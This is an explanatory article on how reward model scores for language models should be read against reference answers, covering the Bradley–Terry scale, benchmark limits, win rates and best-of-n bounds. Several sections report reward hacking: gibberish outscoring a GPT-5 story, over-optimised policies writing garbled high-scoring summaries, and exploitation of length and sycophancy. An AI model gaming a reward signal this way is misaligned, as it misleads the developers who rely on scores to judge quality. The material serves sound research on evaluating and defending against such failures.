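# Comparing reward model scores with a reference answer

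## What a reward model's score means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response compared with others to the same prompt. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores that one of the highest-ranked reward models gave two responses to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A string of gibberish scored +43.75, and a story by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored +30.63.

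Language model developers care about such numbers because they train models on them. People are too slow and expensive to judge every response a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to it, and use its scores from then on. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model that writes the responses is called the policy. GPT-5's story is the reference answer here, a response to the same prompt that the experimenters chose in advance for comparison. The gibberish scored 13.12 higher, and this difference is called the reward gap. Any reader can see that the gibberish is the worse story, but the meaning of the 13.12 is less obvious. Neither score means much by itself, because of how reward models get their scale.

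### Learning a score from pairs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a reward model using a method that is still standard. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The training data contained no target scores for individual summaries, so training adjusted the model's scores to fit the labellers' choices.

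The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

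loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all pairs, with x for the prompt. Some values:

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss on that pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Most of the learning comes from pairs near the top of the table. The gradient on a pair's two scores is proportional to one minus the probability in the middle column, so it is about a ninetieth as large for a pair with a gap of 4.6 in the right direction as for a pair with a gap of 2.2 in the wrong direction. Past a gap of about five in the right direction, the data hardly constrain how large the gap gets.

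By the formula, a gap of 13.12 means odds of about 500,000 to one in favour of a person picking the gibberish over GPT-5's story. This is absurd as a prediction about people. The labelled comparisons support the formula's probabilities only for the kinds of pairs they cover, and they presumably don't include pairs of a competent story and multilingual gibberish.

### The constant that the loss leaves free

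Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Take any function C(x) of the prompt, add it to the score of every response to that prompt, and nothing changes:

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma: two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences. C could be +5 for stories about dogs and −300 for long division, and no number of labelled pairs would determine it, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. The constant a real network ends up with for each prompt depends on where training started and how the network generalises. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) concludes that one can read differences in reward as log-odds, but not single scores.

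GPT-5's story scored +30.63, on a scale with no fixed maximum. The same reward model gave +28.75 to GPT-5's answer to a question about the worst thing in a graduate student's life, but that doesn't mean the story was better. A related reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama, gave GPT-5's answer to the story prompt +14.38, but the lower score doesn't mean that this model is stricter.

The zero point is also arbitrary, and developers set it for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. A score of −1 then means that the response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, and that average changes as the policy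 does. With Stiennon and colleagues' method, a score of −1 is less informative, because a single shift sets only the average across the dataset, and C(x) can still vary between prompts.

Doubling every score keeps the order of the responses but doubles the gaps between scores. This changes the loss, so the training data constrain the scale to some extent. After training, whether rescaling matters depends on how the scores are used.

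### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of returned responses without changing the policy's weights. The size of the change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. By this measure, selection pressure grows slowly with the number of samples, from about 1.8 for n = 16 to 5.9 for n = 1,024.

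Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, which is typically the supervised model: the language model after fine-tuning on example answers and before any reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise is then

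average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ supervised model),

where β sets the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. For the reading of scores the second reason is the important one, since a score on unfamiliar text has no comparisons behind it.

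C(x) drops out of both procedures. In best-of-n all the candidates answer the same prompt, so a common shift cannot change the winner. In reinforcement learning, the best possible policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

supervised model's probability × e^(r(x, y)/β).

A shift multiplies this by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and normalising the probabilities to sum to one cancels that factor. Rafailov and colleagues give this result as a second lemma. In practice a large offset can make training less stable, which is why scores are centred, but it doesn't change the policy that training aims at.

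The size of the gap between two scores does matter in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that would beat a good reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their scores differ by about 2.3. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten, although a human reader would see little difference in quality. They also doubt that a learned model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If they are right, much of the change that training makes to the policy depends on distinctions that the labelled pairs barely support.

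Reward hacking occurs when this pressure raises the score without improving the responses. The policy has learned features that earn reward but aren't what people wanted; Zhang and colleagues list excess length and sycophancy among the forms that earlier studies documented. Over-optimisation is the same problem viewed over the course of optimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising, while quality by an independent standard, such as human raters or a separate reward model that nobody optimised against, improves for a while, levels off and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual experimental setup, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and train a smaller reward model on its preferences. They then optimise a policy against the smaller model and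 track the policy's score on the gold one.

### What accuracy benchmarks test

People choosing a reward model usually look at a benchmark first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with four pre-written responses, one right and three wrong, and the reward model passes if it gives the right one the highest score. Random guessing would score 25%. One domain, made up of questions with several right answers, has its own scoring rule. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's story, had the highest average, 84.1.

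The two results are compatible. An accuracy benchmark tests how well a reward model ranks existing responses, which other models or people wrote without regard to its scores. A policy in training produces different text, and increasingly produces whatever scores well.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the difference matters a good deal. They worked mainly in mathematics, where quality can be judged by whether the answer is correct. They used 14 reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions, and up to ten of them to train policies with PPO. The reward models' scores on two older benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, correlated only weakly with how well the optimised policies solved problems. Kim and colleagues also measured over-optimisation by plotting the reward model's scores and true quality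 as selection became stricter, then dividing the area between the two curves by the area under the true-quality curve. The design of RewardBench's mathematics section accounted for about 3% of the variation between reward models on this measure with one policy, and 1% with the other.

The weak correlation is partly a fault of particular test sets, and a better set of given responses can correct some of it. The right answers in that section are short human solutions, about 219 tokens long on average, and the wrong ones come from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF that tended to produce long-winded solutions. A reward model could therefore separate the two by length without assessing the mathematics. Kim and colleagues then drew three right and three wrong solutions from a range of language models, and required every right one to score higher than every wrong one. The share of variation explained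 rose to 94% and 84%.

Other results are mixed, and accuracy tends to predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models and the results of best-of-16 sampling. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those with decent to good scores produced similar policies, and some of the top scorers barely helped when they were trained from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and treated each in turn as the ground truth. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with that of PPO, and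 reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report the newest and least encouraging figures in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain from training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that ought to be harmless. Their ground truth was itself a reward model, so the result is somewhat uncertain. Their theory suggests that accuracy predicts so little because it counts harmless and harmful mistakes alike. A mistaken score below the policy's average usually does no damage, because training moves probability away from that response anyway, but a mistakenly high score on something the policy already tends to write can draw the policy towards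 it.

*R-Align* (2026) reports two runs that trained the same small policy under the same settings, using different reward models with comparable benchmark scores. Both reward models were of the kind that writes out a judgement. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, code and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed.

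Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, say that the ultimate test of a reward model is the quality of the language model trained with it, but that this test is prohibitively expensive to run each time. Comparison with a reference answer is a less expensive way to examine what the benchmarks leave out. It compares the score of text that a policy or an attacker produced while pushing the score up with the score of a good answer to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, C(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the gap between the scores, which is the only quantity that training on pairs made meaningful.

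## What a reference answer is used for: zero point, yardstick and supposed ceiling

Subtracting the reference answer's score removes the arbitrary constant, but the meaning of the difference depends on why the reference is used. Researchers use reference answers in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

The least demanding use of reference answers is to set a zero point, by defining the average score of a set of responses as 0. The responses can be good or bad, as long as the same ones are used for every measurement.

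A reference answer used as a yardstick is compared with other responses to the same prompt. Either a person reads a response next to the reference and picks the better one, or a reward model scores both. The quality of the reference matters a lot, because a poor answer is easy to beat.

Treating a reference answer as a ceiling means believing that no answer could be much better and that no answer should score much higher. The first claim is sometimes true, as with a correct and complete solution to a long-division problem. The second claim is about the reward model, and it follows from the first only if the model's scores track quality on every text it might have to score. Someone makes both claims if they reason that GPT-5's story is about as good as a five-sentence dog story gets, so its score of +30.63 must be near the top of the scale.

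### Where references come from

The origin of a reference limits what it can support.

| Reference answer | Zero point | Yardstick | Ceiling on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | Yes | Yes, if one knows who wrote it and for whom | Often not |
| Sample or average from the supervised model | Yes | Only for improvement over the starting point | No, since the point of training is to exceed it |
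| Written by a stronger model | Yes | Yes, and a demanding one | Sometimes, on easy prompts |
| Certified as honest | Yes, if every prompt has one | Yes, though honest answers can be mediocre | Only where the task has a best answer |

The table has no column for a ceiling on scores, because none of these references can guarantee one.

A zero point doesn't need a reference for each prompt. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations subtract the mean score on a calibration dataset from each new score, then divide by the standard deviation of the calibration scores. The division also changes the unit. If the standard deviation was 4, a rescaled gap of 1 corresponds to an original gap of 4, which means odds of about 55 to one instead of 2.7 to one.

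Samples from the supervised model are easy to produce, and every RLHF project has them. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) optimised systems with a reward model and used these samples as a yardstick. Their AI judge, a language model that picked the better of two responses, chose the optimised system's response over the supervised model's in 60% to 80% of comparisons. That is decent evidence that the optimisation helped, but a response can beat a weak model's and still be poor.

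A stronger model's answer, such as GPT-5's story, sets a harder standard. It also has that model's typical length and formatting, which may raise or lower the reward model's score regardless of the content.

A certified answer has passed some check outside the reward model, such as a grader verifying a proof. The check gives some assurance that the reference answer didn't get its score by exploiting the reward model. But it covers only that answer, so it doesn't show how the reward model will score other texts.

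### Reddit posts and their authors' summaries

All three uses appear in the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). Its models are tiny by current standards, but few later experiments combine human readers, a reward model and human-written references in this way.

The references were "TL;DRs" (too long; didn't read), the short summaries that Reddit users add to their own posts. The team started from about three million posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

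These summaries worked well enough as a zero point, but their average score depended on how the team had filtered them. The summaries the team removed scored more than 0.5 lower on average, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to one against them. If the team had kept them, the average would have been lower and every policy's score would have been higher, even though the policies' own summaries were unchanged.

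A reference answer can serve as a yardstick for comparing policies. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes labellers choosing the better of two summaries, one by a policy and one by the original poster. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller policy only 43% of the time.

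Some of that success came from length. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. To correct for this, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the 6.7B policy's win rate fell to about 65%, so length explains less than half of its lead over the references.

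These margins are modest on the reward model's own scale. If the gap were the same on every post, a win rate of 65% would correspond to a gap of about 0.6 points, and 70% to about 0.85. Real gaps vary, and some must be larger, but this clear success for human feedback amounts to an average advantage of less than one point. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the gibberish scored more than 13 points higher than GPT-5's story.

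The references also helped the team check whether the labellers' standards shifted over months of work, since a shift would make early and late results hard to compare. Most batches included pairs of a reference and a supervised model's summary. Neither source changed, so a change in how often the labellers preferred one to the other would have suggested a change in the labellers. That rate stayed roughly constant.

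In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist fairly questioned how much it means to beat this yardstick, because the people who judged the final summaries were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. If so, the policy's win is unsurprising, since it had learned these labellers' tastes and the Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries knew nothing about them.

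Stiennon and colleagues have a partial answer. In these evaluations the labellers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, so their preferences weren't unusual. But the researchers had written the instructions and trained the labellers to match their own judgements, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Readers who had not contributed to the training data would have been a better test.

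The references were also written for a different purpose from the one they were judged on. The labellers judged how well a summary would serve a reader who couldn't see the post, whereas a Reddit user writes a TL;DR for people who can scroll up and read the whole post.

### The references as a ceiling on quality

Labellers also graded summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7B feedback-trained policy got the top overall grade 45% of the time, the references 23% and the 6.7B supervised model 20%. Labellers therefore saw room for improvement in roughly three out of four references, and the policy's summaries were often better.

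One of the paper's examples shows that a person's summary of their own post can lose marks. An 18-year-old asked whether a girl he had taken out several times saw the relationship as he did. His own summary got 7 for coverage but only 4 for accuracy, presumably because it called the feelings "obviously mutual", which the post does not establish. The grading rules capped accuracy at 5 for any summary containing a statement that wasn't in the post. The summaries from both feedback-trained policies got full marks on every dimension.

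OpenAI concluded that its models had probably not reached human level, since the reference summaries were "not the highest possible quality". A careful professional given the labellers' instructions might well have written better summaries than both the posters and the policies. The team did not pay for such summaries because collecting enough to train on would have been too expensive.

The references did even worse on news articles. The standard dataset, drawn from CNN and the Daily Mail, uses the bullet-point highlights from the news sites as reference summaries. Labellers gave these an average score of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Those sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length.

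Because this result was odd, the researchers checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point of the article, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated these references perfectly would have scored lower than a program that copies three sentences.

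ROUGE, an older scoring method that was for many years the usual automatic measure of summaries, has a built-in ceiling. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference, so a copy of the reference gets full marks and nothing can score higher. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the feedback-trained policy. When they used ROUGE to select summaries by best-of-n, quality peaked sooner than with a reward model, and at a substantially lower level. So a score with a fixed maximum can go wrong too, if people can improve on the answer that earns it.

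A reward model has no such limit. This helps when a policy writes something better than the reference, because the score can rise to reflect it, but the score can also keep rising when the summaries get worse.

### Pushing the score too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model. They took an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three-quarters of the final set of comparisons, and used PPO to train a range of policies against it. The policies differed in β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labellers then compared samples from each policy with the reference summaries. For each degree of optimisation, the researchers could compare how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the references with how often the reward model predicted they would.

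Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

According to the appendices, three of the policies trained against this reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the supervised model. The over-optimised samples in the paper come from a policy at about 250. One reference in that set is a plain sentence by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unfair rent arrangement follow nearly the same pattern, including the misspellings. They keep the rough gist of each post,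 but no one would prefer them to the references.

The training data suggests that the policy's score was the unreliable part of the gap. The zero point was sound. The references hadn't changed, and around half of the reward model's roughly 47,000 training comparisons set a reference against a model's summary, so it had plenty of evidence about how references compare with ordinary summaries. Only about 2,600 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy was at a KL divergence of just 1.8. The most heavily optimised source in the data, a best-of-63 system, was at 3.2, so nothing in the data resembled the output of a policy at 250.

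According to the blog post, the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. The post doesn't define "best", but the context suggests it means the samples that people liked most. If so, scoring above the average reference was desirable because the policy was actually writing better summaries, and they got worse only somewhere beyond about the 99th percentile.

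That percentile comes from one reward model on one task, so it may not work as a general warning line. It also pools reference summaries of different posts, so the arbitrary constant for each post affects the ranking. A reference in the 99th percentile may be an excellent summary, or a decent summary of a post for which this reward model scores every summary highly. Some later training methods nevertheless build a limit based on the reference's score into the reward.

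KL divergence is also an unreliable warning threshold. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, labellers rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO as similar in quality, even though the PPO policies had moved much further from the supervised model.

### The reference's own score depends on its wording

The reference answer's score rests on better evidence than the score of strange text, but it doesn't measure only content.

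Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries to test what their reward models responded to. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, so it was sensitive to who did what. In another test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of references from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The 1.3B model scored the unaltered reference higher in only 34.3% of pairs, compared with 74.5% for the 6.7B model. The smaller model had probably learned to reward such questions anywhere, because more than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where they are common.

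Adding four irrelevant words to a reference would therefore have raised its score from the smaller model in most cases. A policy's lead over the references would then have shrunk, even with no change in its summaries.

Larger and more recent reward models have similar weaknesses. Wu and colleagues took the pairs in RewardBench, the older benchmark on which top reward models exceed 95% accuracy, and altered them in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some changes were artificial, such as wrapping everything in quotation marks, and others were ordinary paraphrases and typing errors. All ten of the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy. The best of the seven that output a numerical score lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

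The mathematics problems gave the clearest result. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had depended on the formatting. With the length cue that Kim and colleagues found in the same problems, a reward model had at least two ways of doing well there without following the argument.

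Wu and colleagues report that some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the scores drastically, which is the more worrying finding for a comparison with a reference answer. If the scores of both responses in a pair move together, their ranking stays the same. In an attack or an evaluation, though, the reference usually has one fixed wording, and if a paraphrase would have scored three points lower, using it would have made the reward gap three points larger. GPT-5's +30.63 is the score of one version of the story. Scoring several paraphrases of each reference would show how much of a gap depends on wording, and it would take very little effort.

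Training can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. On the harder conversations in the benchmark, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 16.6 points to 8.7, even though they had trained it only on paraphrases. But its accuracy on the unaltered pairs dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%.

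## Win rate, reward gap and mean score: what each number says

If each prompt has one reference answer with fixed wording, a hundred prompts give a hundred reward gaps. Papers usually summarise these with a win rate, a mean gap or both. The two measures can rank two policies differently, and "win rate" can refer to either of two quantities.

### Definitions

Four measures matter here.

- The win rate under the reward model is the share of prompts on which the reward gap is positive, meaning that the response outscored the reference. A gap of exactly zero usually counts as half a win.
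- The win rate by an independent standard is the share of prompts on which human raters or another independent judge prefer the response to the reference. It doesn't use the gaps at all.
- The mean reward gap is the sum of the gaps divided by the number of prompts.
- The soft win rate is the average of sigmoid(gap). A gap of 1 counts as 0.73 of a win, and a gap of −1 as 0.27.

The win rate under the reward model shows whether a policy or an attack raised the score, but only a win rate by an independent standard shows whether the responses got better. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's story counts as a win under the reward model, although any human reader would prefer the story. A team that trains a policy against a reward model and reports a win rate from the same model has measured only how well the optimisation worked.

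A win rate from human raters also requires fewer assumptions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines it as the average probability that a judge prefers the response, and notes that this doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. People's preferences therefore needn't reduce to a single score. The win rate does require judgements on the kinds of pairs being compared.

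The soft win rate depends on the Bradley–Terry formula more than the other measures do. If the formula held exactly, the soft win rate would predict how often people prefer the response. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward model scores aren't calibrated probabilities, and recommends a separate calibration step for any application that needs them. For example, the soft win rate would count the gibberish story as an almost perfect win.

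Some judges give a preference between 0 and 1, which can be counted in different ways. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a hard count, where anything above 0.5 is a win, with a soft count that averages the preferences and a rounded count that treats everything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. The soft count gave more accurate rankings. On a reward model's scale, the rounded count's tie band would cover gaps of up to about 0.1 in either direction.

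There is a theoretical case for win rates in general. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that an evaluation based on preference data has to be a kind of win rate if it meets two conditions. With a single prompt, response and reference, it must go up whenever the probability of preferring the response goes up. And it must weight prompts, responses and references by how often they occur. The only evaluations that qualify are averages of

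h(probability that the judge prefers the response to the reference),

where h is any strictly increasing function. If the probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving them as they are gives the soft win rate, and taking their log-odds gives the mean reward gap. The ordinary win rate under a reward model qualifies only if one treats the model's ranking as the preference itself, with probabilities of 0, ½ and 1.

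So the theorem doesn't settle whether to use the soft win rate or the mean gap, but it does show how they differ. In Wang and colleagues' example, the responses with win probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009 in soft win rate but by 2.3 in gap. Anyone who doubts that a reward model can tell these responses apart has reason to be wary of the mean gap.

### Three prompts and two policies

Here is an invented example.

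| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Win rate under the reward model | Mean gap | Soft win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 10 | 5 | | | |
| Policy A | 31 | 11 | 6 | 100% | 1 | 73% |
| Policy B | 29 | 9 | 50 | 33% | 14.3 | 51% |

Policy A beats every reference by one point. Policy B loses to the reference by one point on two prompts but gets an extremely high score on the third. A therefore has a much higher win rate than B but a much lower mean gap.

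Whether to believe the win rate or the mean gap depends on the score of 50. A gap of 45 is far outside the range that labelled pairs constrain, so B's mean gap rests almost entirely on the least trustworthy score in the table. But an investigator would most want to see that score, because it suggests that B has found something the reward model badly overrates. The win rate doesn't show this, since a win by 45 counts the same as a win by 1, and neither does the median gap, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. It makes sense to report the win rate and the mean gap together and to look at the largest gaps individually.

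An option can also have a high win rate but large losses. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares an option that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The risky option wins 90% of the time, but its mean score is −1.1. Training on comparisons alone moves a policy towards the risky option. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, also settled on the risky option in all 20 of Yu's runs.

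The measures also differ in how much they depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale. The next table gives the results for policy A and then policy B after three changes to the scores. Each change applies to the references as well as the responses.

| Measure | Original | Add 100 on prompt 3 | Double every score | Divide by 50 on prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16; 29.3 | 49.3; 62.7 | 32; 58.7 | 14.0; 13.0 |
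| Mean reward gap | 1; 14.3 | 1; 14.3 | 2; 28.7 | 0.67; −0.37 |
| Soft win rate | 73%; 51% | 73%; 51% | 88%; 41% | 66%; 42% |
| Win rate under the reward model | 100%; 33% | 100%; 33% | 100%; 33% | 100%; 33% |

Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores changes the mean score but not the win rate or the reward gap. If a paper reports mean scores for the policy and the references over the same prompts, subtracting the references' mean from the policy's cancels these constants and gives the mean reward gap. The constants don't cancel if the two means come from different prompts.

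Doubling every score lowers B's soft win rate from just above half to well below it, because the two narrow losses become more decisive while the big win already counted as almost a whole win. Dividing only the third prompt's scores by 50 reverses the order of the mean gaps. This rescaling is worth considering because one point doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on a riddle as on an essay, especially for large gaps.

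The win rate under the reward model doesn't change under any transformation that keeps the order of the scores for each prompt, even if the transformation differs between prompts. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this property to argue that reward models should also be judged by wins. The usual theoretical measure of a reward model's error is the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards. Multiplying all the scores by ten can make that error huge without changing which response best-of-n picks. Instead, they count how often the reward model and the true reward rank two ordinary responses differently, and show that this error can be zero while the squared error is arbitrarily large.

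### How far selection alone can raise a win rate

One of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues beat GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time, and another beat them every time. But ordinary sampling can also produce a 97.6% win rate under a reward model.

Draw n + 1 responses to one prompt from the same model, and suppose that no two have the same score. Set one aside at random as the reference and let the reward model pick the best of the other n. The pick loses only if the response set aside happens to be the highest-scoring of all n + 1. Every response is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of a loss is 1/(n + 1), and

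win rate of best-of-n against a fresh sample = n/(n + 1).

That is 80% for 4 samples, 94.1% for 16 and 97.6% for 40. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give this argument as intuition in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, then prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound in general.

Even a reward model that gave every response a fixed random number would produce the same 97.6% win rate with 40 samples. Human raters would then prefer the selected response half the time, because the selection had nothing to do with quality.

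The gap doesn't need to be large either. Suppose the scores of a model's responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 40 then scores about 1.1 points above the average response, and the soft win rate is about 73%. The reward model scores the selected response higher in nearly every comparison, but by its own formula, people would prefer the other response more than a quarter of the time.

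Best-of-40 is also mild optimisation. The usual formula gives it a KL divergence of 2.7, compared with about 250 for the policy that wrote the misspelled gymnastics summary. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

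Ties can keep the win rate below n/(n + 1). Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one scoring higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time, but a fresh sample matches it half the time. The win rate therefore levels off at 75% if ties count as half a win, 50% if they count as losses and 100% if they count as wins. More generally, if a model gives its top-scoring answer with probability e and ties count as half, selection can't push the win rate above 1 − e/2. Ties matter a lot for a question such as the capital of France, and for any judge that gives whole-number grades, but they hardly matter for stories, where exact repeats are rare.

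A step in Sriraman and Block's proof limits how far a best-of-n win rate under the reward model can exceed the true win rate, as judged by an independent standard. Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as the underlying model does, so the difference is at most n times the share of ordinary pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. If 1% of pairs are ranked wrongly, a win rate of 94% under the reward model with 16 samples guarantees a true win rate of at least 78%. With 100 samples, the possible error reaches 100 percentage points, so nothing is guaranteed. The actual error will usually be smaller than this limit, but as the number of samples grows, the guarantee weakens while the win rate under the reward model climbs towards 100%.

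### References from a different model

The n/(n + 1) result assumes that the reference is a fresh sample from the model that wrote the candidates. A GPT-5 answer set against a small model's responses is not. For a fixed reference, what matters is the share p of the small model's ordinary responses that outscore it. Best-of-n loses only if all n samples fail to, so

win rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one response in 20 outscores the reference, best-of-16 wins 56% of the time and best-of-40 wins 87%. If only one in 100 does, best-of-40 wins 33% of the time. When the reference comes from the same model, the fraction p of responses that outscore it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average best-of-n win rate is again n/(n + 1).

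Sriraman and Block extend their analysis to an arbitrary comparison model, on one condition. There must be a number L such that the comparison model never produces any response more than L times as often as the model that writes the candidates. The same condition gives a simple extension of the result above. Since the comparison model produces hard-to-beat responses at most L times as often, the chance of losing is at most L times as large, and without ties

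win rate under the reward model ≥ 1 − L/(n + 1).

With L = 3 and 40 samples, best-of-n still wins at least 92.7% of the time.

Their own theorem is about true quality. It compares best-of-n with any other policy one might have hoped to match, using the true win rate against the comparison model. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short by at most

L × n × ε × log(1/ε) + coverage term,

where ε is the share of ordinary pairs on which the reward model and the true reward disagree. The coverage term measures how much of the other policy's output n samples are too few to find, and it shrinks as n grows. The rest of the bound is the cost of reward hacking, which grows with n. L multiplies it because the reward model's mistakes may be up to L times as common in comparisons with the other model's responses.

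Sriraman and Block also propose stopping that growth by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M of the samples instead of always taking the best. Against the model's own samples, the win rate under the reward model then settles near 1 − 1/(2M) (96.9% for M = 16) as the number of samples grows. Against a different comparison model, the win rate may take many more samples to settle, since that model's scores could bunch at the cutoff.

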